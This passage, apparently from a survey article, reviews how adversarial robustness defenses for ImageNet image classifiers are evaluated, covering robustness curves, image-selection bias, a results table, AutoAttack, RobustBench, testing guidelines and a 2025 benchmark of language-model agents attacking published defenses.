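Both studies recommend replacing a single score with a robustness curve. For each image, the tester runs the attack at different budgets, using binary search to find the smallest budget at which it succeeds. Plotting the share of images on which the attack fails at each budget shows where one model overtakes another. The curve solves only the problem of choosing an arbitrary budget, because it still has every weakness of the attack used to produce it.

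### Images chosen in advance

Some of the early papers tested only on images that the network had classified correctly without an attack. Under an untargeted attack, this choice raises accuracy by a factor that is easy to calculate:

accuracy on selected images = accuracy on all images / clean accuracy

For Qin and colleagues' ResNet-152 at ε = 4, selection would raise 39.7% to 57.4% (39.7 / 69.2), a gain of almost 18 points with no change to the network. At ε = 16, it would raise the denoising network's 7.5% to 11.2%.

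With random resizing and padding, Inception v3 scored 97.3% on clean images that the defense's designers had selected. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* tested the same kind of defended network on 1,000 randomly drawn validation images, where it scored 77.0%. Inception v3 without the defense scored 78.0% on that random sample, so both results are consistent with a small loss from resizing. Because the designers selected their images, the 97.3% is not comparable with ordinary accuracy figures from other papers.

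The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks also affects how success rates are calculated. The benchmark calculates an untargeted attack's success rate over only the images that the model had classified correctly, but a targeted attack's rate over all images.

### The defenses side by side

The table lists the white-box results for each kind of ImageNet defense. "Random" means the attacker aimed at a randomly chosen class, and "any" means any wrong class counted as a success.

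| Defense | Budget | Goal | Attack | Accuracy left | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training | ε = 16 | Targeted | Up to 10 steps | 1.3% | Kannan and colleagues |
| Logit pairing (released ResNet-50) | ε = 16 | Random | PGD, up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% | Engstrom and colleagues |
| Logit pairing (released ResNet-50) | ε = 16 | Any | PGD, up to 1,000 steps | 0.1% | Engstrom and colleagues |
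| Five input transformations | Relative Euclidean length 0.01 | Random | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% | Athalye, Carlini and Wagner |
| Random resizing and padding | ε = 8 | Random | EOT | 0% | Athalye, Carlini and Wagner |
| Guided denoiser | ε = 4 | Random | PGD through the denoiser | 0% | Athalye and Carlini |
| Multi-step training, ResNet-152 | ε = 16 | Random | PGD, 2,000 steps | 39.2% | Xie and colleagues |
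| Multi-step training, ResNet-152 | ε = 16 | Any | 200 steps, 20 starts | 6.3% | Qin and colleagues |
| The same with denoising blocks | ε = 16 | Random | PGD, 2,000 steps | 42.6% | Xie and colleagues |
| The same with denoising blocks | ε = 16 | Any | 200 steps, 20 starts | 7.5% | Qin and colleagues |
| Multi-step training, ResNet-152 | ε = 4 | Any | 200 steps, 20 starts | 39.7% | Qin and colleagues |
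| The same with denoising blocks | ε = 4 | Any | 200 steps, 20 starts | 38.9% | Qin and colleagues |

The input defenses failed at smaller perturbation budgets than the other defenses, even though the attacker had a harder goal. Ensemble training and logit pairing failed even under targeted attacks. Only the networks with multi-step adversarial training kept substantial accuracy in any of these tests, and at ε = 16 they did so only against attacks that targeted a random class.

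*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* supports this ranking. The team ran the same untargeted FGSM, iterative and momentum attacks on eight ImageNet models, including the ensemble-trained, logit-paired and denoising networks and models defended by JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction or random resizing. The denoising network was clearly the most robust. Most of the attacks took 20 steps of 0.15ε, enough to cross the permitted range, but they started from the clean image and had no restarts. The test is therefore better evidence for the order of the defenses than for how robust any of them is.

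Part of the denoising network's lead may reflect a trade-off with accuracy on clean images. In this benchmark, it classified 64.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 73.5% for the ensemble-trained network. The logit-paired network classified only 49.0% correctly, yet gained little robustness.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many of the problems above arise because researchers choose the attack on their own defense. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks by Croce and Hein, removes most of that choice. It has fixed settings and combines methods that tend to fail for different reasons:

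- Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that start with large steps, shrink them when progress stalls and return to the best point found so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss and the other a ratio of logit differences.
- A third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer.
- The last changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients cannot stop it.

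The ratio in the second version of PGD is

loss = −(f_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

With the logits 6, 5, 0 and −1 from the beagle example, the ratio is −(6 − 5) / (6 − 0) = −0.17. Multiplying all the logits by 100 could cause an attack that maximizes the cross-entropy loss to fail, but it would not change this ratio.

An image counts as correct only if it survives all four attacks. Evaluators who use AutoAttack don't have to choose the goal, the loss, the step size or, for the most part, the number of steps. They still have to set a sensible budget and avoid selecting easy images. AutoAttack also isn't tailored to any particular defense. Its square-patch attack helps somewhat when an input-cleaning step has no useful gradient, but random defenses can disrupt the queries it relies on, so they still need an attack designed for them.

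*RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack and restricts which kinds of models can enter. Its paper reports more than 120 entries across all categories, but few of the early ImageNet defenses seem to have appeared on it. Liu and colleagues took five ImageNet models from the leaderboard for their 2023 study: a ResNet-50, a wide ResNet-50 and three transformers. Their table lists the feature denoising network separately and cites its original paper as the source, which suggests that the leaderboard did not include it.

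That study tested 55 ImageNet models with FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and five transfer attacks. Its best architecture was a Swin transformer, a network that processes an image in patches and gradually merges them. After adversarial training, it had more than 60% robust accuracy at ε = 4. Liu and colleagues trained their own networks with three attack steps per update, compared with 30 for the ResNets of 2018 and 2019, so the improvement did not come from stronger training attacks. They credit the architecture and training choices that reduce overfitting, such as averaging the network's weights over time.

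The study's results also suggest that training at ε = 16 lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. The denoising network classified 65.4% of unaltered validation images correctly, compared with 72.4% for a ResNet-152 trained at ε = 4 and 78.2% for one with no adversarial training. On a newer set of photographs collected to match ImageNet, the three scored 49.0%, 60.0% and 66.9%. But the denoising network did slightly better than the network with no adversarial training on art and cartoons (43.5% against 40.5%), perhaps because adversarial training makes a network rely more on shapes than on textures.

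### Rules for testing a defense

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, in response to the same run of failures. They ask defenders to state the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge before running any attack. Such statements would have exposed several of the differences above, including that one paper's "white-box" attacker knew about the defense and another's did not. They also ask for an adaptive attack and for checks on whether that attack works, including a comparison with gradient-free attacks.

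Such a comparison casts doubt on some results in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. Under the white-box iterative attack at ε = 8, the CIFAR-10 network with JPEG compression kept 3.2% accuracy, but NATTACK reduced it to 0%. A defense that trains several networks to make different mistakes kept 12.2% under the iterative attack and 2.4% under NATTACK. The white-box attacks were too weak, since NATTACK did more damage in both cases with less information. The benchmark used the same parameters against every defense and left their effect for later study. This makes comparisons simple but goes against the advice to adapt the attack to the defense.

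Qin and colleagues suggest checking whether perturbations look like random noise, which is often a sign of misleading gradients. This check needs no further attacks. They tried it on two CIFAR-10 networks, each trained with two-step attacks. The perturbations looked like noise for the network with ordinary adversarial training, which had 0% accuracy under their strongest attack, but not for the network with the linearity penalty, which kept 44.5%. However, a judgment by eye is weaker evidence than a successful attack.

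DeepSec, a platform for comparing defenses, appeared in the same year as the guidelines, but its tests were still flawed. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini found that DeepSec attacked defenses with examples computed on undefended models, implemented some methods incorrectly and averaged its results over attacks. The first and third mistakes had already inflated scores in 2017.

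Recent evaluations are better in some respects. In 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues reported results under both PGD and AutoAttack, and the gain from their feature module was far smaller under AutoAttack, the stronger test. But work on diffusion purifiers still relies on approximate gradients, few attack steps and small samples when exact attacks take too much computation. The standard test has improved most for ordinary deterministic classifiers, where a fixed set of attacks works well.

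### Can a language model break a defense?

Designing an attack for a particular defense still takes expert work. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that defensive distillation, once the leading defense, lasted less than a year before Carlini and Wagner found an attack that defeated it. If software could design such attacks, researchers could test a defense against an informed attacker before publishing it.

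Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests how well large language models can attack published defenses without human help. The model receives a defense's code and must produce adversarial examples. The benchmark also includes easier defenses written as exercises, like homework problems or hacking-contest puzzles. The team built an agent, a program that lets a language model write code, run it and respond to the results.

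| System | Exercise defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| The team's agent | 75% | 13% |
| A stronger language model | 54% | 21% |

The system that did better on the exercises did worse on real defenses, so exercise scores are a poor guide to practical skill. The team attributes the gap to real code being much harder to attack. A published defense may depend on old software libraries and have several interacting components, with no indication of which component contains the weakness.

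These results date from March 2025, and newer models may well do better. Even with a 21% success rate, an automated attacker could be useful for screening, because anyone can check the adversarial examples it finds. A failed attack would be much weaker evidence, because the 2025 systems failed on about four out of five real defenses. A defense that survived such an agent could easily be as weak as those that experts broke in 2018.
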